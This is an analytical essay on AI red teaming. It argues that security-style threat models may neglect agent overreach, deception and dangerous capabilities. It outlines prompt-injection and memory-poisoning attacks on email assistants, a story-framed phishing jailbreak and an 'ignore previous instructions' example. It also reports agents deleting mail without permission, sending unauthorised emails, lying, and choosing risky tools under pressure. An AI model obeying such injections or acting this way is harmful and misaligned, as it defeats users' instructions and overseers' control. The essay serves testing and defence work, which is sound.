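# How Product-Security Framing Shapes Which AI Risks Red Teams Look For

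## Product security, red teaming and the question of crowding out

AI red teaming means trying to make an AI system fail so that its owners learn how it can fail. Companies and governments red-team chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human oversight. Much of the method comes from application security, the part of computer security that deals with software products. Many red teams have kept that field's central habit, product-security framing, which means treating the system as a product that attackers will try to hijack, abuse or defraud.

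The product-security framing suits a company worried about theft. It less clearly suits other concerns about advanced AI, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, misleading its developers, or acting in ways nobody can readily stop. Crowding out would mean that testing for those risks shrinks because money, staff or attention goes to security testing instead.

### What application security protects

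OWASP's *Security fundamentals*, part of a guide for software developers from a non-profit security organisation, describes security as control over who can interact with information, what they can do with it and when. Security people summarise this as three properties, the "CIA triad". OpenSSF's *CIA Triad*, a glossary entry from an open-source software foundation, gives their usual meanings. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see the information. Integrity means that nobody improperly changes or destroys it. Availability means that the people entitled to it can get it when they need it. At an online bank, a leaked statement is a failure of confidentiality, an altered balance a failure of integrity, and a site that goes down on payday a failure of availability. In the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the entry *security objective*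 consists only of these three terms.

None of these properties is defined in terms of an attacker, and a careless employee can destroy a database as thoroughly as a burglar can. Teams specify the attacker in a threat model, a statement of what they want to protect, from whom, and by what routes harm might come. *AI Red-Teaming Design*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, explains the idea with a bank that hires people to break into its own vault. The bank gives the team lockpicks and rope if it fears cat burglars, or personnel files if it fears a smooth talker who persuades a clerk to open the vault. It can run either exercise well and learn almost nothing about the other danger.

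### How red teaming reached AI

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. After the 1973 Yom Kippur War, Israeli intelligence had a unit whose job was to argue against the prevailing view. The Pentagon similarly set up formal red-team units after the September 11 attacks in 2001 and trained officers to challenge the assumptions behind a plan.

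Computer security took up red teaming in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency began sending teams to probe classified systems, and commercial "tiger teams" followed in the 1990s. These teams had a narrower job than military red teams. In the words of NIST's *red team* entry, the group exists to "emulate a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities". AI developers therefore inherited two traditions under one name. A military-style red team can ask whether the organisation's own AI agent might become the problem, while a team that emulates an outside adversary has to broaden its brief to ask that.

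Microsoft's AI red team started with traditional security vulnerabilities and later widened its scope, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). Most people, though, first heard the term in August 2023, when thousands of visitors to the hacker conference DEF CON signed up to attack eight language models. They tried to get the models to produce, for example, a wrong answer to a maths problem or a fake credit card number. CSET responded with *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, which said that the AI world mostly used the term for typing clever prompts, an activity closer to stress-testing software than to breaking into anything. A year later, CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) reported some more clarity but many open questions. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025) said that the AI definition was still "fuzzier" than the cybersecurity one,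 and that people were using "red-teaming" interchangeably with capability elicitation, which means testing a system to find out what it can do. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) says that the field "lacks a coherent theoretical foundation".

This history gives little support to the idea that security people simply took over AI testing. In 2023, CSET complained that red teaming by prompting addressed misuse and malfunction but neglected security proper, such as theft of the model itself. The research literature shows a similar gap. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. None of the AI papers reported scanning or vulnerability analysis, which are ordinary stages of a cyber exercise, and none of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component.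 Academic papers may not reflect what companies do, but these suggest that AI red teaming adopted the terms of security faster than its methods.

### Attacks on a product and dangers from a model

Prompt injection hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, so that the system serves the attacker instead of the user. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) gives the example of an email with hidden text that causes the user's assistant, when it summarises the email, to send the user's mail to a stranger. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model does what its developer trained it to refuse. Simply rewriting the request as a poem has worked on a variety of models.

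Abuse is broader, and covers any harmful use of a product that its provider forbids, with or without a jailbreak. In 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used its model for a largely automated set of cyberattacks. Fraud is abuse committed for money. Rescorla retells a case in which researchers got a usable phishing email from a model by asking for a story about a persuasive ticket-company employee called Bob, and then for the email in which Bob offers Alice exclusive concert tickets if she sends her card details.

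Each of these cases involves somebody who wants the bad outcome. The other group of risks can arise from what the model itself is able or inclined to do.

A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or breaking into networks unaided. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, cites a finding that leading language models had overtaken PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology lab protocols. Such a capability could cause harm without a security breach, because a model could help someone grow a pathogen while its owner's data stays confidential, intact and available.

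Deception is when a model gives people or graders false or misleading signals in pursuit of some goal, without anyone telling it to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by over 100 experts, mentions a game-playing AI whose excuse for not answering another player was that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside its authority and people cannot readily stop or correct it. Rescorla mentions a Meta employee who worked on safety and alignment and whose AI agent tried to delete all her messages. The agent plainly exceeded its authority, but whether the episode counts as a small loss of control depends on how easily she could stop it.

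Writers disagree about what counts as loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI models, also distinguishes it from single unsanctioned acts in controlled tests. A policy practitioner quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "poorly defined to date". On the widest reading, it includes a chatbot getting round one of its guardrails, so every successful jailbreak is an example. Under the strict definition, no laboratory test can show loss of control, only ingredients of it. The middle definition avoids both results but leaves some room for argument about the word "readily".

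### Capability, propensity and safeguard tests

Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its servers. The agent could pass any one of three kinds of test and fail another. A capability test measures whether the agent can break into a neighbouring system when it tries its best. A propensity test checks whether it breaks in unprompted when its task is to fetch a sales report and a password blocks access. A safeguard test checks whether it refuses when an attacker tells it to break in.

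Evaluators usually run capability tests with safeguards off, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. Some use "helpful-only" versions of a model, which lack the training that makes it refuse. Safeguard tests attack the product as customers get it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a large 2025 competition that found more than 60,000 successful exploits against the guardrails of 19 production systems. The typical AI red-team exercise, as CSET describes it, is a safeguard test. Testers get a list of things the model must not do, then prompt it until it does one. CSET suggests testing guarded and unguarded versions side by side, which would at least show whether the guardrails prevented a harmful output or the model lacked the knowledge to produce it.

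*PropensityBench* (2025) shows why propensity needs to be tested separately from capability. It gave models simulated tools for dangerous actions and put them under pressure, for example by making resources scarce. Models frequently picked the high-risk tools, even though they lacked the ability to carry out such actions unaided. A capability test alone would have correctly passed these models, but it would have missed what they might do once they had the ability. Loss of control requires both capability and propensity, along with what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an enabling deployment environment, meaning that people have put the system somewhere it can do damage.

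All three tests can prove that a weakness exists, but a test that finds none is little evidence that there are none, since the testers may have missed something. Tests of propensity are also complicated by evaluation awareness, because a model may recognise the test and behave differently as a result.

### Four claims that need different evidence

People who say that security thinking crowds out other AI testing may mean that it excludes some risks by definition, omits them in practice, takes resources from testing for them, or misclassifies them when they appear. Any one of these claims could be true even if the other three are false.

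Some definitions support the claim that a product-security framing excludes certain AI risks, and others count against it. NIST defines a red team as a group that emulates an adversary. Rescorla follows a common convention that treats malicious input as a security problem and everything else as a safety problem. Under these definitions, an agent that wrecks a server while trying to be helpful is outside the scope of security red teaming, because nobody attacked anything. CSET makes the same point about testing tools. A tool that uses prompt injection to trick an office assistant into emailing out company secrets will not fully represent the risk of that assistant destroying infrastructure on its own, because the people involved and the meaning of harm are different.

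A server wrecked by an AI agent is still a failure of integrity and availability, so a product-security framing can cover some harms caused by the AI itself. Sinha and colleagues, who want AI red teaming to become a branch of cyber red teaming, explicitly count misaligned systems (ones that act against their developers' intentions) among the new risks. They admit that it is odd for a threat model to treat "the software itself" as the adversary, but they compare it to insider threats, where employees already have access. Definitions this broad weaken the claim that product-security framing excludes some AI risks. That claim looks weakest for agents that cause damage and strongest for dangerous capabilities, where the product may be working perfectly. Even there, abuse testing addresses the danger indirectly, by checking whether the model refuses to help.

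Evidence for the claim about omission has to come from records of what teams tested. Kennedy and colleagues describe a public exercise in autumn 2024, run with NIST's ARIA programme, in which 457 people enrolled. Their tasks were to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser get its facts wrong and a film guide reveal spoilers. The tasks did not cover deception or loss of control. But this was a single exercise whose organisers wanted broad public participation, so it is weak evidence about professional security teams. A series of reports from such teams that all left out these risks, when testing systems that plausibly posed them, would be much better evidence. Reports of security teams testing for these risks would count against the claim. So would proof that a separate team in the same company was testing for them, which a red-team report might not mention.

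Taking resources from other testing is crowding out in the strict sense, and it is probably the hardest of the four to show. The evidence has to include a comparison, either over time or between similar organisations. It might show that a budget line moved, that researchers changed teams, or that a launch deadline left time for jailbreak tests but not for propensity tests. A missing test is not enough, because perhaps nobody ever planned one. The claim would be weaker if both kinds of testing grew together, or if security money paid for isolated test environments that other evaluators then used.

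Misclassification concerns how a company records an incident after it happens. For example, an agent might delete files without being told to, and the company might record an access-control bug. Incident records would support the misclassification claim if they showed that the label led to a fix that didn't address the cause. They would count against it if they showed that the company distinguished the model's own behavior from an attacker's, or that the security fix was the right one regardless of the cause.

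Rescorla regards the deletion of the Meta employee's messages as essentially the same problem as a chatbot's bad answer, except that the incorrect output happened to reach a tool. On this view, the remedy is to assume that the model will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do. A researcher who suspects that an agent was pursuing a goal will find this diagnosis incomplete, but limiting the damage helps whether or not the agent had a goal. The agent incidents of summer 2026 are the main test of this claim.

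One objection to all four is that a team may reasonably skip tests for a remote risk, in which case nothing of value is lost. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), a review, found only weak plausibility for loss-of-control scenarios in the available evaluations. But it attributes the weak rating to the immaturity of evaluation science and warns against reading it as a finding of low risk, so it is a poor argument for testing less.

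### A scale for comparing documents

Testing the claim about omission, in particular, requires a way to compare documents that differ in length and purpose. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) surveyed red-team exercises using a list of questions, including one about the threat model, or risks, each exercise covered. The coverage scale grades the answer to that question on four levels. Each grade describes how one document covers one risk.

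| Level | What the document contains on the risk |
|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing |
| Named | A mention or discussion, but no test |
| Tested | A statement that someone ran a test, without the outcome |
| Tested with results published | The test and its outcome |

Loss of control is absent from the ARIA exercise as Kennedy and colleagues describe it. Sinha and colleagues name misalignment in their discussion.

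The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on an open-weight coding model from Meta, is a harder case. Its section on propensities says that "we report one assessment on propensity toward lapses in epistemic integrity (or honesty)". The report explains that a lapse is an output that contradicts what the model itself has learned. The quoted sentence names a risk, dishonesty, so the grade is above "absent". It also refers to an assessment but gives no result, so on its own it earns "tested". A score next to it would raise the document to the top level. The report reaches that level for dangerous biological capabilities, where it gives accuracy figures on a virology test, including 22% for human experts, and places the model roughly level with them.

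Entering the honesty grade under deception as well would be a mistake, because deception requires a goal, and a model can contradict what it knows merely because a question confused it. A strict grader would record "tested" for honesty and leave deception at "absent" until another passage addresses it. The scale also doesn't measure quality. One assessment earns the same grade as fifty, and a company that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing gets the same grade as one that never tested.

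## How security testers choose assets, attackers and scope

What a red team can find depends largely on choices it makes before testing begins. In a security engagement, the testers and the organisation that owns the system agree on what to protect, which attacker to imitate, where that attacker could get in, what the testers may do, and what counts as success. These choices matter a great deal for an AI agent that manages someone's email, for example, because the agent can do serious damage with or without an attacker.

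### Five scoping decisions

Testers usually start with the assets, the things worth protecting. For an email agent, the obvious ones are the messages and the account password. *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, Microsoft's guide to threat modelling, also lists users' trust and the "integrity of agent actions". Microsoft advises teams to ask what the system should never do. A team might answer that the agent must never delete mail without asking, a rule that would apply whatever caused the deletion.

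Sinha and colleagues recommend that testers next profile the attacker's goals, resources and methods, using intelligence about real attacks. A scammer who can send the user an email but has no password calls for different tests from a thief who has stolen the laptop. A profile also keeps testers from wasting time. Critics of jailbreak research, for example, complain that researchers often ignore whether the attacker could have found the same material with a web search.

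Entry points are where outside material reaches the agent, such as message text, attachments, calendar invitations and add-on tools. Microsoft recommends mapping the system as it really runs, including which tools the agent can use and where a person has to approve an action.

The rules of engagement are a written agreement on scope, limits and legal protection. For the email agent, they might limit the testers to dummy accounts and specify when they can publish a flaw. In Sinha and colleagues' account, the host organisation defines the scope and the desired outcomes. The testers contribute their experience but have to put the host's goals first. A tester who suspects that the agent exceeds its authority even when nobody is attacking it can suggest testing for that, but the host decides whether to include it.

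Finally, testers choose the success condition, such as a private message arriving in an inbox they control. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) advises choosing the harmful outcome early and working backwards to "the various paths that an adversary could take", because this ties the test to something that matters in the real world. But mail can also disappear without an adversary, and a team that follows this advice literally will not look for those causes.

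No team can test everything, so how it ranks risks also matters. Sinha and colleagues would weigh each risk by its likelihood of exploitation, which makes little sense for harms that involve no attacker. Microsoft's guide ranks risks by impact instead, on the grounds that a one-in-a-million behaviour may occur thousands of times a day in a product used worldwide. Ranking by impact gives a severe accident the same priority as a severe attack.

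### Microsoft's threat-model ontology

Microsoft's AI red team describes its tests with a fixed set of categories, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call an ontology. They illustrate it with an assistant that summarises a user's email.

| Category | Meaning | The email example |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or application under test | The email assistant |
| Actor | The person or people the testers imitate | A scammer |
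| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The stages and methods of the attack | An email with hidden text tells the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and show a malicious link |
| Weakness | The flaw that makes the attack possible | The model struggles to tell instructions from data |
| Impact | The harm that follows | The user clicks, and the link steals data or installs malware |

Security testers treat the model as part of the system under attack and assume the attacker is a person. This fits prompt injection well, since a scammer plans the attack and the assistant is only tricked into helping.

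The team also imitates ordinary users who run into a failure by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues criticise AI safety research for mostly assuming an adversary. They think harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it than when someone has worked to extract it. They still use some attack vocabulary for these cases, and their record of a test with a distressed user lists "Defense Evasion" as a tactic.

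The team's harm categories are more restrictive. Security impacts, many of which the team takes from a catalogue of known attacks, include stealing or manipulating data. Safety impacts concern "the generation of illegal and harmful content", such as hate speech or encouragement of self-harm. An agent that empties a mailbox while trying to tidy it has neither produced harmful content nor carried out an attack. A sensible tester would still record the damage, probably as data manipulation, but neither category would lead anyone to look for it. The paper ends with open questions, including how to probe for deception and self-replication.

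### One email agent, scoped twice

Suppose an agent can read a user's mail, send replies, move meetings and delete messages. The user has told it to ask before deleting anything.

Scoping a test of an email agent against an outside attacker is fairly routine. The assets are the messages and the account, and the adversary is a stranger who can send email but cannot log in. Anything the stranger can get the agent to read is an entry point. The testers work on a copy of the mailbox filled with invented messages, and they succeed if the agent sends or deletes a private message on the stranger's instructions.

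Testers can hide an instruction in a message or plant one in the agent's long-term memory. Bryan, Severi and colleagues did this with an email telling an assistant to quietly forward its later replies about company code to an outsider, as reported in *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, a Microsoft whitepaper from April 2025. Testers can also send the user so many approval requests that the user stops reading them, or ask the agent to describe its tools and approval rules, information that would help plan the next attack.

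An agent can exceed its authority to finish a task even when nobody attacks it. Testers then have no adversary to profile when they set the scope. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) start instead with the people the agent affects. They write down what each person values and turn each value into a possible loss. Then they work out which behaviours could cause that loss and which losses are serious enough to need a rule.

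In one example, a calendar agent can list events, change them and send email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease, and the appointment clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, and the user agrees. The agent then emails the user's colleagues and reveals the reason for the change. This is a serious breach of privacy, though the agent was doing its job and no attacker was involved.

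For the email agent, one obvious loss is mail the user wanted to keep. This happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, the Meta employee whose agent tried to delete her messages. Yue had told OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to "confirm before acting". Fortune (2026) quotes her as saying that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records Yue's account that the agent lost the instruction during context compaction, when the software shortens earlier text to fit the model's input limit. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox.

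Each of these details suggests a test. Testers can give the agent a limit, continue the session until compaction happens, and check whether the agent still follows it. They should use a mailbox as large as a real one, because a small one may never trigger compaction. They can also send a stop command from every device the user owns and time the response.

Other tests put an obstacle in the way of the agent's task. The agent might need a file from a locked folder while a colleague's password sits in an old email. Testers can also give the agent an ambiguous order. Bryan and colleagues imagine a user who says "get rid of it" about one database record and an agent that responds by deleting the whole table.

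| Test of the email agent | Follows from the attack scope | Follows from the no-attack scope |
|---|---|---|
| Does it obey instructions hidden in a message? | Yes | No |
| Does a planted memory change what it does later? | Yes | No |
| Can an outsider wear the user down with approval requests? | Yes | No |
| Does it reveal its tools and approval rules to a stranger? | Yes | No |
| Can it send or delete mail without approval? | Yes | Yes |
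| Does it have access that its job does not require? | Yes | Yes |
| Do the logs show what led to each action? | Yes | Yes |
| Does "ask first" survive a long session? | No | Yes |
| Does it borrow a password when a task is blocked? | No | Yes |
| Does it guess when an order is ambiguous? | No | Yes |
| Do its routine emails give away private details? | No | Yes |
| Does a stop command work in time? | No | Yes |
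| Does it report truthfully what it did? | No | Yes |

A good tester could add any of these to either engagement. But testers have limited time and clients pay for the agreed scope, so tests that don't follow from the scope are easy to drop.

Overreach tests are also harder to grade than attack tests. If a private message reaches the attacker's inbox, the attack worked. To grade overreach, someone has to decide what the user had authorised, including things the user never thought to mention. Microsoft has similarly written in a security blog post that an agent can be "working as designed" while taking steps that a person would be unlikely to approve. Overreach tests probably need more runs as well, because the tester has to wait for a failure to turn up in ordinary use, while an attacker can search for an input that works.

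The remedies overlap more than the tests do. If separate software blocks every deletion until the user approves it, it makes little difference whether a scammer or a forgotten instruction caused the attempt. This is a good argument for fixing permissions first. Requiring approval doesn't help much with the calendar agent, though, because the user wanted that email sent and objected only to its contents.

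Some AI developers already test for overreach. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported an increase in "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings", and NDTV reported in February 2026 that the model had sent emails without permission during tests. The system-card finding came from an alignment assessment, so it shows that such testing is practical, but not that security teams do it.

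### Whether the definitions exclude overreach

Microsoft's documents suggest that product-security framing does not by definition rule out failures that need no attacker. The 2025 whitepaper lists several. Under "excessive agency", a manager asks an agent for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent dismisses the employee. Under another heading, an agent whose job is to add entries to a nearly full database deletes all the existing ones to make room. Bryan and colleagues also list "agent misalignment", in which an agent pursues a purpose its user or creator did not want, and note that it can happen without an attack.

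These passages reach the "named" level on the coverage scale. Their scenarios are imaginary, and the only experiment Bryan and colleagues describe in detail is the attack on the email assistant's memory.

Microsoft's red team added seven categories to its taxonomy in June 2026, in *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*. At least six of them involve an attacker or a compromised component. Microsoft includes the seventh, an agent revealing how it works, because this makes attacks easier. It defines one of the new categories, "goal hijacking", through adversarial instructions rather than through goals that drift without an attacker. The announcement cites OpenClaw for its hundreds of software vulnerabilities and malicious plug-ins. It does not mention that OpenClaw had made news four months earlier by deleting an alignment director's email with no attacker involved.

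Microsoft based the revision on a year of red-team engagements. A team that mostly imitates attackers will mainly find attacks, so the new categories are weak evidence of how often agents go wrong when nobody is attacking them, though attacks may well have been the more common problem that year.

Microsoft's advice to other companies narrows in the same way. Its guide to AI risk describes threat modelling as traditionally concerned with motivated adversaries and adds "accidental misuse", but the accidents it lists are all human mistakes, such as relying too heavily on a wrong answer. *Complete AI threat modeling*, a shorter Microsoft template, includes the integrity of agent actions among the assets to protect, but its scenarios call for misuse "based on adversarial intent". A team using the template could list the right asset and still consider only deliberate misuse as a threat to it.

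Yue's case fits the ontology fairly easily, so none of this excludes such cases by definition. The system is the agent, the actor is an ordinary user, the procedure is a routine request, the weakness is that the agent loses instructions, and the impact is deleted mail.

Deception fits the ontology less well. If a model misreports its work in pursuit of some goal, testers can record this only as a weakness in the system, since the ontology has no category for the model's goal. Testers also cannot imitate the model as they would a scammer or a tired office worker. To discover how it behaves, they have to give it a situation and watch. The ontology permits such tests but does little to encourage them.

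### The model as an insider

Sinha and colleagues' comparison of a misaligned model to an insider threat offers a way to bring such cases back into security.

Comparing an AI agent to an employee works well for access. A firewall does not stop an employee who is already inside, and it would not have stopped Yue's agent, which had permission to use her mailbox. The standard precautions also apply to both. A company can limit each employee or agent to what the job requires, record what it does, and require a second approval for anything irreversible.

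The first problem with the comparison is motive. Companies watch for employees with debts or grudges, but an agent may overstep without any motive, as Yue's apparently did when it lost an instruction. If a model does have a hidden goal, testers cannot look for warning signs such as debts, and asking the model may not reveal the goal.

An agent's identity is also less clear than an employee's, because a new prompt or a model update can change its behaviour overnight. Agents may work under their user's account, which makes it hard to tell afterwards who did what. Bryan and colleagues recommend giving every agent its own identifier. That would help with the records, but it would not prevent changes in the agent's behaviour.

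If a company runs a thousand copies of one model, they probably share the same faults, so a copy that checks another's work may miss exactly the errors it would make itself. A company with one dishonest accountant, by contrast, can usually rely on its other accountants to notice.

Deterrence may be the biggest difference between employees and AI agents as threats. Bullwinkel and colleagues say practical security aims to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain, and that laws can discourage attackers by setting out the consequences. An employee could lose a salary and a reputation, but an agent has neither, and one that is just trying to finish a task isn't weighing what happens if it is caught. Developers can train a model to avoid some behaviours, but that changes the model's tendencies, and only a propensity test would show whether the training worked.

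The insider comparison therefore helps testers choose controls but is a poor basis for predictions. Sinha and colleagues wrote in 2025 that misaligned systems seemed to pose very little risk, or showed misalignment only in artificial settings. The incident with Yue's inbox happened in a real setting, but it involved a lost instruction, which is weak evidence of misalignment.

### The case for merging AI and cyber red teams

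Sinha and colleagues argue for merging the two kinds of red team mainly because attackers use whichever part of a system is weakest, whether that is the model or the ordinary software around it. A team that tests only one of these is not imitating a real attacker. The insider comparison is a small part of their case.

Sinha and colleagues also argue that cybersecurity already has much of what AI red teams lack, including formal rules of engagement, shared tools and procedures for disclosing flaws. To show what can happen without good coordination, they cite a case in which researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data from its models. OpenAI fixed the flaw, but Google later released models with the same one. Cyber red teams have already adapted to cloud services and internet-connected devices, and Sinha and colleagues expect them to adapt to AI with help from AI specialists.

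Others argue that AI differs in kind from other software, and want separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding them. They fear that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues reply that even if the systems differ in kind, their vulnerabilities do not, since an adversary takes the easiest route. They add that parts that are safe separately can become unsafe in combination, so somebody has to test the whole system.

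The point about combinations applies to accidents as much as attacks. The point about adversaries is persuasive for the hijacked email assistant, but it doesn't apply to the agent that empties a mailbox on its own. A merged team could still test for overreach, and Sinha and colleagues want it to bring in outside experts where needed, such as virologists for weapons risks. But they call adversary emulation "the defining feature of red-teaming". If a merged team kept that definition, it would test without an adversary only if someone remembered to ask.

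### Hazard analysis

Safety engineers have long had methods that don't assume an attacker. Hazard analysis identifies the conditions under which a system could cause harm. In a fault tree, engineers start with an accident and trace the combinations of failures that could cause it. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), they ask how each stage of a process, such as chemical production, could depart from its design. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) lists the ways each part can fail and the effects of each failure.

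Microsoft's red team used FMEA, interviews and other reviews for its 2025 taxonomy. The team's 2026 additions came from red-team engagements. This difference in method may explain why the 2025 taxonomy includes several failures that involve no attacker, while the 2026 additions are nearly all about attacks.

In a newer method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts examine how the parts of a system interact. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) explains how it applies to AI. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are the system states that could lead to those losses. They then draw the control structure, showing who gives commands to what and what information comes back. Next they look for commands that would be unsafe and for the ways each could come about. A system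 can be dangerous even when every part works as intended. For example, the paper notes that an AI might operate "exactly as it was trained" and still create a hazard.

For the email agent, the loss is the user's mail. One hazard is that the agent can delete messages when the text it reads doesn't include the user's limit. The user controls the agent through instructions and a stop command, and monitors it through notifications. The analyst then asks what happens if the stop command arrives late or not at all. This question leads directly to the failure Yue experienced with her phone, without assuming an attacker.

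Doshi and colleagues extend the method by turning its results into rules that separate software could enforce. For the calendar agent, one rule is that no email may contain details that should be kept private from its recipient. They built a formal model of the agent and had a program search its possible sequences of actions, up to a fixed length. The program quickly found leaks without the rules and found none once they were added. The guarantee covers a simplified model and depends on the medical appointment being correctly labelled as private.

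In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside an imaginary AI company based on real companies' public documents. They found that one role had the authority to expand the agent's deployment but no role had the authority to shrink it. They also questioned whether a 30-minute monitoring delay was short enough, given how fast an agent can act. A test of the model alone would reveal neither problem. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that real companies may have filled these gaps privately.

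Hazard analysis has limits. Carlucci and colleagues set aside fault trees, HAZOP and FMEA as poorly suited to gradual failures or to harm from interactions. They also acknowledge that different analysts using STPA would probably draw different diagrams and find different hazards. Barrett and colleagues say their framework does not address alignment. An analyst can list the risk that an agent will send its user a false report, but only a test will show whether it does. Hazard analysis is therefore better used to choose the scope of testing than to replace it.

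Barrett and colleagues point out that STPA also works for security losses, with an attacker as one possible cause among several. An email agent scoped this way would get both columns of tests from one analysis, which seems better than relying on two teams to cover everything between them.

### The charge that AI safety has emptied its terms

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, think AI safety's effect on safety engineering is the larger problem. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they accuse AI companies and safety organisations of "safety revisionism", which means borrowing established terms and removing the content that made them useful. They are most concerned about military AI, where these terms could persuade officials that a system meets standards it has never met.

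They write that safety in engineering means preventing a system from affecting its surroundings in a hazardous way, while in AI it has come to mean alignment or the control of capabilities. A safety case used to be a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system was acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. They object that Google DeepMind's safety framework treats the safety case as a source of targets, when it should be used to show that a system meets targets somebody has already justified.

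They make a similar complaint about red teaming. In cybersecurity, red teaming tests how well an organisation detects and responds to a staged attack. Like CSET, they consider the AI version closer to stress-testing. They argue that replacing HAZOP, fault trees and FMEA with AI red teaming weakens the case that a critical system is safe.

On this account, safety engineering loses out, partly because of the capability testing that others fear security work is crowding out. The email agent supports the point about context, because a model's general resistance to jailbreaks is almost no guide to whether a particular agent will ask before deleting mail. The criticism applies less to Microsoft's red team, which ties its tests to particular products and what they could do.

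Their dismissal of dangerous capabilities is less convincing. They call some of these concerns speculative and regard misuse as an old problem, separate from the failures that safety engineers study. But misuse still needs testing even if it is an old problem, and a model that helps someone grow a pathogen threatens human life, which safety, by their own definition, is meant to protect.

The hardest disagreement is about numerical risk thresholds. In some industries, engineers rate safety functions by how often they may fail when needed, and the strictest level that Khlaaf and Myers West cite allows at most one failure in 10,000. Khlaaf and Myers West want AI in critical systems to meet such thresholds, with the public deciding through democratic institutions how much risk to accept. They argue that a system that cannot meet an established threshold should not be used in a weapon or a power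 station. Carlucci and colleagues explain that nobody can yet set such numbers for loss of control, because there is no accepted way to break the risk into measurable steps, no catastrophe to learn from, and no propensity test mature enough to supply the figures. For agents that AI companies already use internally, they recommend combining model tests with hazard analysis and checking over time that the controls still work.

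## What security checklists and testing tools cover

A team without the time or staff for a hazard analysis can start from a published list of risks. OWASP, the security non-profit, publishes two prominent top-ten lists, one for applications built on large language models (LLMs) and one for AI agents. These lists affect what teams test, because software can now turn each entry into a set of tests.

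### From a list to a report card

*Red Team Plugins* lists 157 test modules, or plugins, for Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool. Most of them write hostile prompts aimed at one weakness. Promptfoo's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* assigns plugins to each of OWASP's ten entries for agents, so a company can select the whole list with one line in a settings file. The tool adds "strategies" such as jailbreaks, sends the prompts to the agent and grades the answers. For OWASP's LLM list, Promptfoo describes the result as a "comprehensive report card" of the ten vulnerabilities and their severities.

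A risk therefore gets a test module, a pass rate and a line in the report only if it is already listed or someone adds it. Promptfoo lets users write their own policy and generates tests for it, and it advises them to define prohibited behaviours that go beyond conventional security and privacy. But someone has to think of the risk first, and the report card looks complete even when that risk is missing.

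Scores can also be limited to attacks. Strands Agents' *Red teaming*, the documentation for another testing tool, compares defences by attack success rate. *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, which summarises guidance from an industry body called the Cloud Security Alliance, suggests a similar measure, the percentage of attempted exploits that succeed. If an agent empties a mailbox during routine tidying, neither figure changes, because nobody attacked it.

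### What the lists name

OWASP (2026) released the current LLM list on 3 August 2026. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) introduced the agent list in December 2025, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. *AI security testing*, from the related OWASP AI Exchange project, has a shorter list of threats for testers to consider with agents.

Each list's grade in the table is based on the entry closest to the risk. For loss of control, that entry in OWASP's 2025 LLM list is *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*. Checklists propose tests but don't report any, so their highest possible grade is "named".

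| List of risks | Loss of control | Deception | Dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP, LLM applications, 2025 | Named: damaging actions "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction" | Absent: the closest entry, "Misinformation", does not require a goal | Absent |
| OWASP, LLM applications, 2026 | Named: "excessive agency" | Absent: the closest entry is still "misinformation" | Absent |
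| Sotiropoulos and colleagues, agents, 2025 | Named: "self-directed action" | Named: "concealment" | Absent |
| OWASP AI Exchange, key agent threats | Named: "agent escape" | Absent | Absent |

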